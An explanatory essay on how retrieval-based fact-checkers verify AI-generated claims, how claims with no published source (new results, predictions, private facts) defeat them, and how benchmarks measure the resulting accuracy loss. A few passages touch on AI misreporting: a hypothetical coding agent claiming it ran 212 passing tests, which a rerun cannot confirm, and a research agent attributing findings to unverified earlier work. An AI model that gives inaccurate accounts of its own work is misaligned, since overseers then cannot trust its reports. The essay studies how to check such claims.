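# Checking AI claims that no published source can confirm

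## How retrieval-based verification works and what it assumes

Retrieval-based verification checks a statement by searching for documents that bear on it, reading them, and deciding whether they support or contradict it. Journalists do this by hand when they check a politician's speech, and since the late 2010s researchers have built programs that do it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mix true and false statements in equally fluent prose, and checking their output is now a common use for these programs. The verifier, meaning the person, model or program that decides whether to accept a claim, doesn't need to know the answer beforehand and only has to find the right text and read it correctly.

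A verifier can find only what is in the published record, which is everything written down and open to its search at a given date. The record includes encyclopedias, journal articles and news archives, but not unpublished laboratory notebooks or next year's inflation rate. Because the record grows, the same claim can get a different verdict a month later.

Retrieval-based verification is appealing partly because it helps people supervise AI systems on work they could not do or fully judge unaided. Methods for this kind of supervision are called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes supervisors who have a capable but untrustworthy AI system and no straightforward way to be sure that any of their decisions is correct. Documents help such supervisors a great deal. Someone with no medical training cannot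 say whether two drugs interact, but can usually tell whether a paragraph on a regulator's website says that they do. This check relies on an expert having already answered the medical question. The paper's proposed "sandwiching" experiments rule out this help. In them, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model whose knowledge falls between theirs and the experts'. Until the experts grade the result, the non-experts may use nothing from them, "including preexisting written materials". The rule fits because the experiments are a rehearsal for supervising AI systems that outperform the best experts, on whose work there may be no expert literature.

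### The procedure, step by step

Current methods split a response into units, retrieve evidence for each and aggregate the judgements (*ElementCheck*, 2026). In practice, this takes five steps.

The first step is to split the answer into single claims, because one sentence of a biography can contain a correct birth year and a wrong birthplace. FActScore, a 2023 metric for biographies, called these claims atomic facts. Splitting can remove context that later steps have to restore. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* that nobody can check the claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" without knowing which film. Too much splitting can also change a claim's meaning. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting what people "said they thought", which a FActScore-style splitter turned into a flat statement of what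 they believed. Too little splitting can also cause errors. The same paper describes a dense biomedical claim that a model judged correctly only after it was split into three.

Some methods also discard statements at this point. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected in *VeriScore* (2024) that earlier metrics treated every claim as verifiable. Their metric keeps only claims that someone could plausibly prove true or false, so it drops opinions and metaphors. It keeps an unpublished measurement because it filters claims by type, regardless of whether any document mentions them.

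Next the program writes search queries. This is hard because the text that would refute a claim may share few words with it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which is refuted by a sentence calling Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island. A query about the islands of Fiji might not return that sentence.

Retrieval then ranks documents or sentences by their similarity to the query, either by counting shared words (with rare words weighing more) or by comparing vectors that represent meaning. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) combines the two methods, scoring each sentence as R = αS + (1 − α)B, where S is similarity of meaning, B is word overlap and α sets the balance. With α at 0.9 and the correct abstract already supplied, the top five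 sentences included at least one piece of the marked evidence for 94% of the claims in the development set. Such a ranking always returns the most similar text available, even when that text is not very similar to the query.

In the fourth step, a model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues told their models to use only the supplied evidence, which is the usual rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) uses a small model to estimate the probability that a document it already has supports each fact. A fact counts as supported at 0.80 or above and refuted at 0.25 or below. If the score falls in between, the system searches the web, using only sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and the model scores the fact again.

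The last step combines the verdicts. The simplest method, used in *DailyReport* (2026), divides the number of claims that the checker verified as correct by the number of claims extracted. A true claim that nobody has published therefore lowers the score as much as a false one. Vinod and Erk instead give the separate verdicts to another LLM, which weighs them against the original claim. On 300 biomedical claims, replacing this LLM with a majority vote cut their system's F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong acceptances and missed ones) from 66.7% to 52.1%, a larger drop than removing web search caused.

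### From FEVER to current systems

The procedure took its standard form with FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the opening sections of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of the claims by negating them, swapping one name for another, or making them broader or narrower. In a separate round, annotators who had not been shown the original sentence looked for evidence in Wikipedia and labelled each claim. Thorne and colleagues also built a simple system that retrieved pages, selected sentences and then judged each claim. It labelled 50.91% of the claims correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. When it also had to produce the right evidence, its score fell to 31.87%.

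*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, which applies the same idea to science with 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts of research papers. The claims came from citation sentences, where one paper describes another's findings, so each claim came with a pointer to the abstract most likely to settle it. The claims in both FEVER and SciFact were therefore drawn from existing documents. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it makes the claims far more likely to have a source than claims picked at random from an AI system's output. Wikipedia had enough evidence to settle about three in four claims in FEVER's training set.

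Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) searches the live web instead of a fixed collection. It splits an LLM's answer into facts, rewrites each so that it stands alone, discards irrelevant ones, and by default runs five Google searches for each remaining fact. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements, and cost about a twentieth as much as the raters. DeepMind's paper called this performance superhuman. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". In a separate test by Zhao and colleagues, SAFE matched the majority view of three annotators on 84.48% of 786 facts from biographies, and it took 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response.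 Those annotators could consult the whole internet, so the test compared SAFE with a more careful search of the same sources.

The design is still in use. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reran SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. But harder material has shown the design's limits. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested such checkers on "deep research" reports, which are long syntheses of technical literature written by AI agents. Evidence for a sentence in such a report is often scattered through a paper, and a checker that reads only search snippets misses it. The paper's own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, writes varied queries, and has an LLM summarise the documents it finds. It then searches each document for details that the summary may have dropped. If the evidence still looks thin and budget remains, it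 repeats the process; otherwise it returns a verdict with reasons. With both systems using GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 55.9% for SAFE, and cost $1.16 per claim.

The gap probably overstates the newer system's advantage somewhat. Huang and colleagues built the answer key by letting checkers, including two versions of DeepFact-Eval, challenge human specialists' labels. The specialists accepted a challenge when its evidence was better. Huang and colleagues concede that this process can fit a benchmark to the behavior of the systems that take part. On SciFact, whose labels DeepFact-Eval did not influence, it still agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

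### Three verdicts, and why "supported" is not "true"

Most later work uses FEVER's three labels, supported, refuted and not enough information, under various names. The definitions are stricter than everyday usage. In DeepFact, a sentence counts as supported only if sources cover every factual element in it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. If any element is contradicted, the whole sentence is contradictory. If none is contradicted but at least one is unsettled, the sentence is inconclusive. FEVER's annotators had to leave "Shakira is Canadian" undecided even when given a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because that sentence did not rule out dual citizenship.

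All three labels describe a relation between a claim and some text. Wadden and colleagues labelled pairs of claims and abstracts because, they wrote, labelling a scientific claim true or false outright would require a team of experts to carry out a systematic review. When they ran their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one paper supporting the claim that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown favourable results against coronavirus and another refuting it. Both labels can be correct, even though the claim can't be both true and false. Huang and colleagues similarly criticise checkers that only compare a report with its own citations, because a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

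The not-enough-information verdict is the hardest to interpret. A verifier may return it because no relevant document exists, because the search missed one, because the claim is too vague, or (in Vinod and Erk's system) because the web contradicts the document in hand. Training has made the verdict even harder to interpret. FEVER's claims with this label came with no evidence, so Thorne and colleagues trained their model to assign it using sentences taken at random or from the nearest page. The model could learn from these to recognise irrelevant passages, so its verdict mainly reflects what the search returned and gives the reader very little information about the claim.

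Some systems and scores don't distinguish "refuted" from "not found." Vinod and Erk's system treats a low probability of support as refutation, but the probability could also be low because the passage doesn't address the claim. Huang and colleagues merged the contradictory and inconclusive classes into a single "unsupported" class before computing the accuracies above, so a checker could score well there without being able to tell a false claim from an undocumented one.

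### What the procedure takes for granted

Retrieval-based verification rests on four assumptions, the first of which is that a source exists. Benchmark builders usually ensure this in advance. The specialists who wrote the research questions for DeepFact had instructions to avoid speculative or forward-looking ones and to ask for facts that public literature could support. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, their verifiers work as literature reviewers and cannot run an experiment when the literature has no answer.

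The checker must also be able to reach the source. FActScore, which looks at a single Wikipedia page, marked a true statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because it had opened the page of an actor, Lanny Flaherty, instead of the film's page. Limited time can keep a checker from a source just as limited access can. When Huang and colleagues hid claims with known answers among those that doctoral specialists were checking in their own fields, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Most of these claims contained a planted error, so the specialists' mistakes were mainly accepting false claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing evidence that AI agents had gathered.

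The assumption that sources are independent is easier to overlook. If ten news sites copy one press release, a search finds ten supporting pages that all come from one source. If the press release came from the company whose AI system made the claim, the search has only found the claim again. Asking another model does not solve this problem. *MARS* (2026), a study of LLM claims about malicious software, notes that a further model call is not an independent source of ground truth, and that the study's own support labels do not establish that a claim is correct.

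Finally, retrieval-based verification assumes that the source is right. The survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023) notes that new research can make earlier evidence obsolete and that studies of the same question can reach different conclusions. If published sources wrongly contradict a correct new finding, a verifier that relies on them will mark the finding as refuted and cite them as evidence.

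### Two claims, one with a source

FEVER includes the claim "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The splitting step leaves it unchanged because it is already a single claim. The system runs one query for where the riots happened and another for which county has the most people. The search returns one Wikipedia page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that lists it as the country's most populous county. Both pages are needed to support the claim, and the verdict is "supported".

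Suppose an AI system running a chemistry laboratory reports that a compound first made last week melts at 214 °C, and nobody has published anything about it. Splitting works as before, and the claim passes a filter like VeriScore's because a thermometer could settle it. The query is easy to write, and the search engine returns its nearest matches, as it always does, perhaps a page on a related compound and a textbook chapter on melting points. The verifier then has trouble judging the claim from these results. The related compound melts at a similar temperature, and a lax verifier might accept that as support, an error that Huang and colleagues found in general-purpose research agents. (Measurements of how often verifiers err when the source is missing are discussed later.) A strict verifier returns "not enough information". A system like DeepFact-Eval would write new queries and search until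 its budget ran out, then return "inconclusive".

Further searching cannot help, because the checker needs a second measurement. This is a claim beyond the record, meaning that no document available to the checker states, supports or refutes it. If the AI system had misread its instrument and reported 204 °C, the same queries would have returned the same pages, and the strict verifier would have given the same verdict.

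## Why a claim may have no source: new results, predictions and private facts

The compound in the last example has no published melting point because it is a week old. Other claims lack a source because the event they predict hasn't happened, or because the people who know the answer keep it private. A strict verifier returns "not enough information" for all of these claims. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that a claim can be true or false even when the available evidence doesn't settle it. What to try next depends on where to find evidence that would let a competent person accept or reject the claim.

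### Where the settling evidence is

A claim is a new result if nobody has written down evidence that would settle it, but someone could start work now and produce that evidence. The AI system's own assertion doesn't count as evidence, since the question is whether to believe it. The melting point qualifies, and so does a theorem nobody has proved.

A claim is a prediction if only future events can provide the evidence to settle it. For example, economists can estimate next year's inflation rate, some better than others, but nobody can confirm the figure today.

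A claim is about a private fact if the evidence that would settle it already exists in someone's memory, files or machines, but the checker has no access to it. Such facts can stay private for a long time. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* reports that the Chamberlen family, who invented the obstetric forceps in the 17th century, kept the device secret for three generations for commercial reasons.

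The wording of a claim does not reliably show which kind it is. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a benchmark in materials science, describes judging whether a proposed hypothesis will hold up as predicting future results. Nobody has run the experiments, so there are no reference answers (answers already known to be right) to grade against. By the definitions above, though, such a hypothesis is a new result, because a laboratory could start the experiment today and waiting without running it would settle nothing. The outcome of a ten-year drug trial is also a new result, though a very expensive one, because somebody has to do the work to obtain it.

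A prediction can also be mistaken for a statement about the present, as with "This system is safe to deploy." *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) argues that anyone who calls a system fit for purpose is predicting that it will perform acceptably in future uses. A company may add that its red team, the people it pays to attack the system, found no faults. That is a private fact about a search, and Burden notes that a failed search doesn't imply that there are no faults.

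Contested claims differ because they do have sources. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) reserves the verdict "uncertain" for claims that relevant evidence addresses but does not resolve. More reading may help with these. Reports of personal experience are harder to classify. The survey *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) excludes them as neither assertions about the world nor verifiable. This seems too quick, since "I had chest pain yesterday" is about something that happened, and doctors act on it. It is better to treat the pain as a private fact, because the person can testify to it but cannot share the evidence.

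### Claims that only look new

A claim can also look new because the search missed its source. The same survey notes that nobody can determine whether evidence is available until retrieval has run. Even if retrieval finds nothing, the checker knows only that one search failed. In 2025, for example, people at OpenAI mistakenly claimed in public that GPT-5 had found new solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found the answers in old papers.

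Almost any claim is new if it is described narrowly enough. A prompt in *HARPA* (2025), a system for generating research ideas, gives the example of repeating a well-known experiment on a specific day. Following this prompt, a language model rewrites a claim in four progressively more general versions, and another system then looks for earlier work on each. This measures how specific the claim has to be before it counts as new. Suppose a claim gives the melting point of a compound, and a search for that exact compound finds nothing. A search for its chemical family might find that most members melt between 200 and 230 °C, so only the exact figure would count as new.

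The statement "nobody has done this before" is a claim about the published record, and one of the hardest to support. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) examines a research agent's claim that earlier methods had never separately tested a certain idea. The abstracts of four related papers were available, but an abstract doesn't list every experiment in a paper, so both the automated and the human assessment found the claim unverifiable. *FactReview* (2026), a system for reviewing papers, sets the more modest task of comparing a paper's contribution with the closest earlier work and describing the overlap and the remaining difference. A reviewer can finish that task, but it doesn't rule out closer work.

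### Three questions to ask of any claim

Claims with no published source differ in whether anyone knows the answer, whether anyone could find out today, and how much finding out would cost. The last two need separate answers. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), which evaluates research ideas, uses a five-point scale for whether anyone could credibly verify an idea's main claim. The scale runs from "essentially impossible" to a rigorous plan that can rule out alternative explanations. Graders are told to ignore the budget because a separate score covers it. Otherwise, a claim that is expensive to check would get the same low mark as one that can't be checked. The middle of the scale is useful for claims on which people can gather only indirect or unreliable evidence.

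| Kind of claim | Does anyone know the answer? | Could anyone find out today? | At what cost? | What can stand in for a source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New result | Nobody, apart from the source under test | Yes, by starting the work | From seconds of computing to years of trials | Proof, experiment or expert review |
| Prediction | Nobody | No; people can only estimate | Mainly the wait | A score once the outcome is in; until then, the forecaster's track record |
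| Private fact | Yes, whoever holds the evidence | Only with the holder's consent or under legal compulsion | Often little for the holder; a dispute or a lawsuit for the checker | Access, through an audit or logs |
| Source missed by the search | Yes, and someone has published it | Yes | Another search | None needed |

An unpublished fact can matter far more to other people than to those who hold it. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in patients with suspected heart attacks. Nine of the 49 patients on the drug died, compared with one in the placebo group. The investigators put the difference down to chance, and the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons. The results stayed unpublished until 1993, although publishing them would have cost little. Meanwhile, doctors widely prescribed other drugs of the same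 class, and researchers had to run further trials to confirm that these increased mortality.

### Missing sources, missing competence and unfollowable reasoning

A claim may be hard to check because no published source can confirm it, because the checker lacks the competence to judge it, or because no human can follow its justification. These conditions are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

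The only obstacle to checking the melting point is that no published source records it. Any chemistry student could understand the claim and, given a sample, test it. A more distinguished chemist couldn't check it without a sample either.

Sometimes a source exists, but the reader lacks the competence to interpret it. Suppose the only source on the two drugs from the previous section is a pharmacology paper that reports their interaction as a percentage change in the area under a concentration curve. A lay reader who finds the paper cannot tell whether the change is large enough to be dangerous, but a pharmacist could check the claim without any new evidence.

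The remaining case comes from mathematics. Some published theorems have computer-generated proofs that fill terabytes of disk space. The theorem may be simple enough to explain to a teenager, the paper announcing it is easy to find, and specialists understand the method, but nobody could read the proof in a lifetime. Confidence in the proof therefore has to come from a program that checks the steps.

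These conditions can also occur together. If an AI system produced a new theorem with a proof of that size, a checker would have no source to consult and would be unable to follow the reasoning. Solving one problem would not solve the other. A second laboratory or a second proof can supply missing evidence without making the original reasoning easier to follow.

### Hard cases

Alan Turing's 1934 fellowship dissertation is a good test of the definitions. In it, he set out to prove the central limit theorem, which says that under certain conditions the sum of many small independent errors approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution. Aldrich (2009), in *England and Probability in the Inter-War Years*, reports that Turing found nobody in Cambridge interested in the work. When he considered publishing it, someone told him that Lindeberg had given an almost identical proof in 1922,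 so his main theorem was not new. But the dissertation also contained much of a converse to the theorem (roughly, that Lindeberg's condition is necessary as well as sufficient), which was unpublished at the time, according to *Alan Turing and the Central Limit Theorem*.

For a mathematician outside Cambridge in 1934, the converse fitted the definitions of both a private fact and a new result. Turing's proof was in a dissertation that outsiders couldn't read, but anyone with enough skill could have proved the converse independently. In such cases the checker can either get access to the document or prove the result, whichever takes less work. Theorems allow this choice because a proof is equally good whoever finds it. A claim about what someone said in a meeting doesn't, because nobody can work out independently what was said. The dissertation is now online, so the converse is in the record.

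King's College could read the dissertation but needed expertise to judge it. One referee, Abram Besicovitch, had studied under the probability theorist Andrey Markov. He traced the problem from Laplace to Lindeberg and wrote that the paper would have been an important event fifteen years earlier. The other referee was Ronald Fisher, the leading figure in English statistics. He called the subject "decidedly unattractive" and sent a report so thin that the college asked for a fuller one. The difference was partly a matter of taste, but, as Aldrich describes it, English statisticians of the time also more or less ignored the continental literature that Besicovitch knew well.

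A drug's effect can remain a private fact because a company withholds its trial data, as happened with the antidepressant reboxetine. The German institute IQWiG, which assesses treatments, identified 16 trials with at least 4,600 patients. The manufacturer, Pfizer, refused to supply the unpublished data, so IQWiG could analyse results for only about 1,600 patients and concluded that it could make no statement on the drug's benefit or harm. After wide publicity, Pfizer provided most of the study reports, and IQWiG changed its conclusion to "no benefit proven".

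A verifier that searched only journals would have found favourable papers on reboxetine, but IQWiG had noticed that data were missing. *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression* (Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues, 2010) combined published and unpublished trials. Patricia Dimond, a trade journalist, reports that it covered 13 trials of acute treatment and 4,098 patients, that data on 74% of those patients were unpublished, and that the unpublished trials changed the balance of benefit and risk from positive to negative. Published documents supported the claim "reboxetine works", but they could not confirm that all the trials taken together showed a benefit. A checker who asks only whether reboxetine works gets "supported" and has no reason to look for private evidence.

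Some apparent forecasts are private facts, because the evidence that settles them already exists but hasn't been published. Suppose an AI system states on 5 April that consumer prices rose 0.4% in March. The statistics office has finished its calculation and will publish the figure on 12 April. The checker can still wait a week and score the claim, but a correct answer is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it would have been in February. By April the figure could have leaked, whereas in February it didn't exist yet.

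The last case is a coding agent that reports, "I ran the test suite and all 212 tests pass." *FactReview* has a rule to split statements whose parts require different evidence, and this report makes two claims. One is that the tests pass, a new result that anyone with the code can check in minutes by running them. The other is that the agent ran them before saying so, which is a private fact about the past. Rerunning the tests settles only the first claim, but the second matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the agent's next report.

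A log can settle such a claim only if the agent couldn't have written the log itself. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* describes a comparable failure, in which a research agent attributed two findings to an earlier piece of work. Auditors traced the wording to a summary in the agent's own evidence files but found no independent copy of the source, so the attribution remained unverified.

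### How one announcement needed several checks

On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, about work by its AI model Claude. In the accompanying paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how copies of Claude searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Claude picked out a family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria, where the gene for the enzyme sits beside an array of repeated DNA. The work produced four different claims, and no single check could cover them all.

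The repeats' position beside the gene is a new result, and another group can confirm it by examining the same sequences. Confirming the pattern should take far less effort than finding it did. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports the company's figures of 950 agents working for 21 hours on a type of analysis that can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

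Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he suspected the system could be a new mechanism for gene editing. That would be a new result too, but a much more expensive one to confirm. The company's researchers had not determined what the sequences do, and finding out would require laboratory experiments.

Whether the enzyme family was "novel" depends on whose knowledge counts. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. Another bioengineer said that many people in the field knew of them. Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any previously published work describing the system, which can be true even if others knew of the enzymes. A 2023 patent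 filing covers several reverse transcriptases, including those Mestre found, so a more thorough search might have found some of the earlier work. Searching for "ARTs", Anthropic's name for the enzymes, would not have helped, because Mestre's group called them "jumbotrons".

The remaining claim was that Claude had made the discovery on its own, with only high-level direction. Mestre had shared drafts and unpublished analyses with Claude, and he suggested that they may have reached the model through training. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he couldn't show otherwise, but that he thought it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction had played a larger part than the announcement suggested. The dispute concerns private facts about prompts, training data and session records. An outsider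 with access to those materials could investigate it without doing experiments, which could establish exactly what the enzymes do but not how Claude came to find them.

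## What happens to accuracy when the source is removed

Claims that no published source can confirm have no reference answers, so researchers grade a verifier on claims that a published paper settles and hide the paper from it. In date-limited retrieval, the search returns only documents written before that paper appeared. The verifier then has to judge the claim as if it were still new, while the researchers already know whether it is correct.

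### The same claims with and without their source

*Matter-of-Fact* applies this method to 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. The researchers gave a language model the full text of 500 recent papers and had it write claims in pairs, one true according to the paper and one false. The false claims had to be plausible and neutrally worded, without giveaways such as "does not". One false claim was that no heat treatment can bring the retained austenite (a soft phase) in a certain stainless steel below 15%, although experiments had reached less than 5%. Half the claims in each set are true, so guessing scores 50%.

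Three models judged the test claims, which came from papers posted between January 2024 and April 2025. Without search, each model saw the claim and 20 worked examples. With search, it also saw the 20 best-matching passages from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, first with the date limit and then without it. In the final condition, each model received the source paper.

| Model | No search | Earlier papers only | No date limit | Source paper supplied |
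|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 68% | 76% | 71% |
| o4-mini | 71% | 71% | 90% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 72% | 71% | 87% | 100% (on part of the test set) |

Searching the earlier literature added at most two points of accuracy. That gain shrinks to one point if GPT-4o-mini can reflect on its answer, which raised its accuracy to 67% without search. Lifting the date limit added between 8 and 19 points, so nearly all the benefit of search came from documents that did not exist when the claim was new, including the source paper and papers citing it. Even when given the right paper, GPT-4o-mini misjudged 29% of the claims.

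In a pilot, the researchers let a system search up to five times with different queries, but its accuracy didn't improve. They also had the models write and run a short program to test each claim, which gave 63% to 68% accuracy. This was a weak test of simulation because each program had ten minutes, no debugging and no specialist materials software.

Given only earlier papers, the models judged 74% to 76% of qualitative claims correctly, but only 61% to 65% of quantitative ones. This would make sense if older papers show the direction of an effect but not its size. The lower accuracy also suggests that the models would struggle to catch a melting point of 214 °C misreported as 204 °C.

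### Stricter, but hardly better at telling true from false

Overall scores barely changed, but the kinds of mistakes the models made changed a lot. Without search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted 87% of the true claims and rejected 56% of the false ones. With earlier papers to read, it accepted only 64% of the true claims and rejected 77% of the false ones. o4-mini also became stricter, accepting 60% of true claims, down from 71%, and rejecting 82% of false ones, up from 70%. GPT-4o-mini became more lenient, accepting 82% of true claims, up from 58%, and rejecting 55% of false ones, down from 75%.

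For all three models, the gain on one type of claim roughly cancelled the loss on the other. The passages changed how readily a model answered "true" but did little to help it tell true claims from false ones. Perhaps the two stronger models found no support for a new result and counted that against the claim, while GPT-4o-mini mistook related passages for support. *Matter-of-Fact* doesn't test either explanation, but later studies of missing evidence have found both behaviors in other verifiers.

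### What acceptance is worth when most claims are false

A benchmark with equal numbers of true and false claims overstates how often a verifier's accepted claims will be true in practice, because most new hypotheses turn out to be wrong. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 screens them using earlier papers only. If its benchmark rates carry over, it accepts 64 of the 100 true hypotheses and 207 (23%) of the 900 false ones. Only 24% of the 271 accepted hypotheses are then true, compared with 74% of the claims it accepted on the benchmark.

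In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, a the rate at which the verifier accepts true claims and r the rate at which it rejects false ones, then

share of accepted claims that are true = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a/(1 − r), here 0.64/0.23, or about 2.8. Odds of 1 to 9 become 2.8 to 9. For accepted claims to be right 95% of the time, the odds would have to reach 19 to 1, which is 171 times the starting odds. A verifier that still accepted 64% of true claims would then have to accept fewer than 0.4% of false ones, instead of 23%.

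The weak verifier is still useful as a filter. A laboratory that tests only the accepted hypotheses runs 271 experiments instead of 1,000 and makes 64 of the 100 possible discoveries. Retrieval helps a little here, because being strict is more useful when false claims are common. Without search, the same model would accept 87 true hypotheses and 396 false ones, so only 18% of those it accepted would be true. *Matter-of-Fact* gives a similar calculation for o4-mini when 1% of hypotheses are true, in which the filter removes about 80% of the experiments and keeps 60% of the true hypotheses. By the formula above, though, only about 3% of the hypotheses that pass would be true, so they are reasonable to test but far too unreliable to treat as facts.

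Rejections also deserve some suspicion. Of the 729 hypotheses that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would reject in the first example, 95% are false, only slightly more than the 90% in the whole batch. The other 36 are true, and nobody will now test them.

### How far to trust these figures

The model wrote the false claims by altering true ones, so they may differ from the errors that laboratories make in practice, where a faulty instrument or an overlooked confounder produces a wrong result that its discoverers believe. The true claims are also unusual, because published papers leave out most dead ends. Nobody knows how the 64% and 77% figures would change on the raw output of a hypothesis generator.

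The human check on the labels was also narrow. One materials scientist judged 100 claims with the source papers at hand and agreed with the labels on 93%, rising to 99% after seeing the model's labels and explanations. This shows that the labels match the papers, but not that anyone could have worked out the answers before reading them. *Matter-of-Fact* nevertheless takes the result as a sign that nearly all the claims are solvable.

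A date limit restricts what a model can search for but not what it was trained on, so the models' training data may have included some of the later papers. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on claims from before and after its stated training cutoff and found differences of about one percentage point. This is fairly reassuring, since a model drawing on papers from its training data should have done better on the older claims. If the models did draw on some of those papers, their accuracy on new results is lower than the table shows, which strengthens the case against relying on earlier papers.

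*Experiments or Outcomes?* (Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, on 615 of the claims. Given only the claim, the models scored between 60% (GPT-4o) and 68% (GPT-5.1), no better than o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored with worked examples. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how the latest systems would perform.

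The same study then gave models only parts of the source paper. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read descriptions of the experiments without their results, its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, and with a random half of the descriptions it fell to 48%. GPT-5.1's accuracy hardly changed. With the results but not the experiments, all five models scored 64% to 66%, far below what the two stronger models in *Matter-of-Fact* achieved with the whole paper, probably because the extracts left out details the claims depended on. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models seldom check whether a piece of evidence actually tests the claim, and instead interpret it to fit the claim.

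Another benchmark, *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026), uses 197 new claims about materials, written by ten specialists rather than a model. The specialists rated the feasibility of each claim from −2 to +2. One claim describes a superconducting alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum. The specialist who wrote it rated it −2 because the magnetism of iron, cobalt and nickel disrupts that kind of superconductivity. The researchers tested o1, o3 and GPT-5 without search. Each newer model agreed better with the specialists, but none agreed with them as well as the specialists agreed with each other.

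The specialists' agreement wasn't especially high either. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it was 0.56 before the authors revised the disputed claims and 0.74 afterwards. Since nobody made the materials, the labels are expert opinion, and a model that was right where the specialist was wrong would be marked wrong. The specialists also found it much easier to invent infeasible claims than feasible ones. New feasible claims tended to be either obvious or impossible to agree on without an experiment.

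### Predicting results from patterns in the literature

A neuroscience test gives more hopeful results for judgement without a source. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench. Test-takers try to pick the original abstract of a recent paper over a version with the same background and method but a different finding. A model's pick is the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the text it predicts better, and the size of the gap measures its confidence. Language models beat human neuroscientists, and a model tuned on the neuroscience literature did better still. Both people and models were right more often when they were confident.

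So a model can have some information about a result without having a document that reports it. It is less clear how much this helps a verifier. BrainBench always presents a right answer and a wrong one side by side, but someone checking a single claim has no altered version to compare it with. *Matter-of-Fact* is closer to that situation, so its scores are the ones to use for planning.

It's also uncertain what the models have learned. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards did well on BrainBench too. The researchers conclude that language models are general learners of patterns, whether or not the input looks like human language. Patterns can predict well, but a method that favours the less surprising text will tend to fail on surprising discoveries, which are often the most valuable. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably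 translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on measurable results drawn from abstracts, so a model's skill at scientific problems is a poor guide to how well it predicts experimental results.

### Fact-checking tests that contain the answer

*Matter-of-Fact* removes later documents. Several earlier fact-checking datasets left them in, which made verifiers look better than they were. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, examined MultiFC, a large collection of real claims paired with search results. Of its 16,244 false or misleading claims, 69.7% had at least one result that appeared to come from a fact-checking article or discuss the verdict. For example, the results for a story about Google Earth finding a stranded woman's SOS included a page from a fact-checking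 site that labeled it a hoax.

A model trained on such claims from the website PolitiFact gave the right label 59.3% of the time when the evidence had leaked in this way, and 25.9% of the time when it had not. The two groups contain different claims, but the researchers also tested the same claims with and without leaked evidence and confirmed that the leak affected accuracy. When they hid the claim and gave the model only the search results, its accuracy across all the PolitiFact claims was 51.3%, compared with 51.9% when it had the claim as well. The model had mostly learned to recognise existing verdicts. It was small by current standards, and a larger model would interpret evidence better, but it still could not use a refutation that nobody had written yet.

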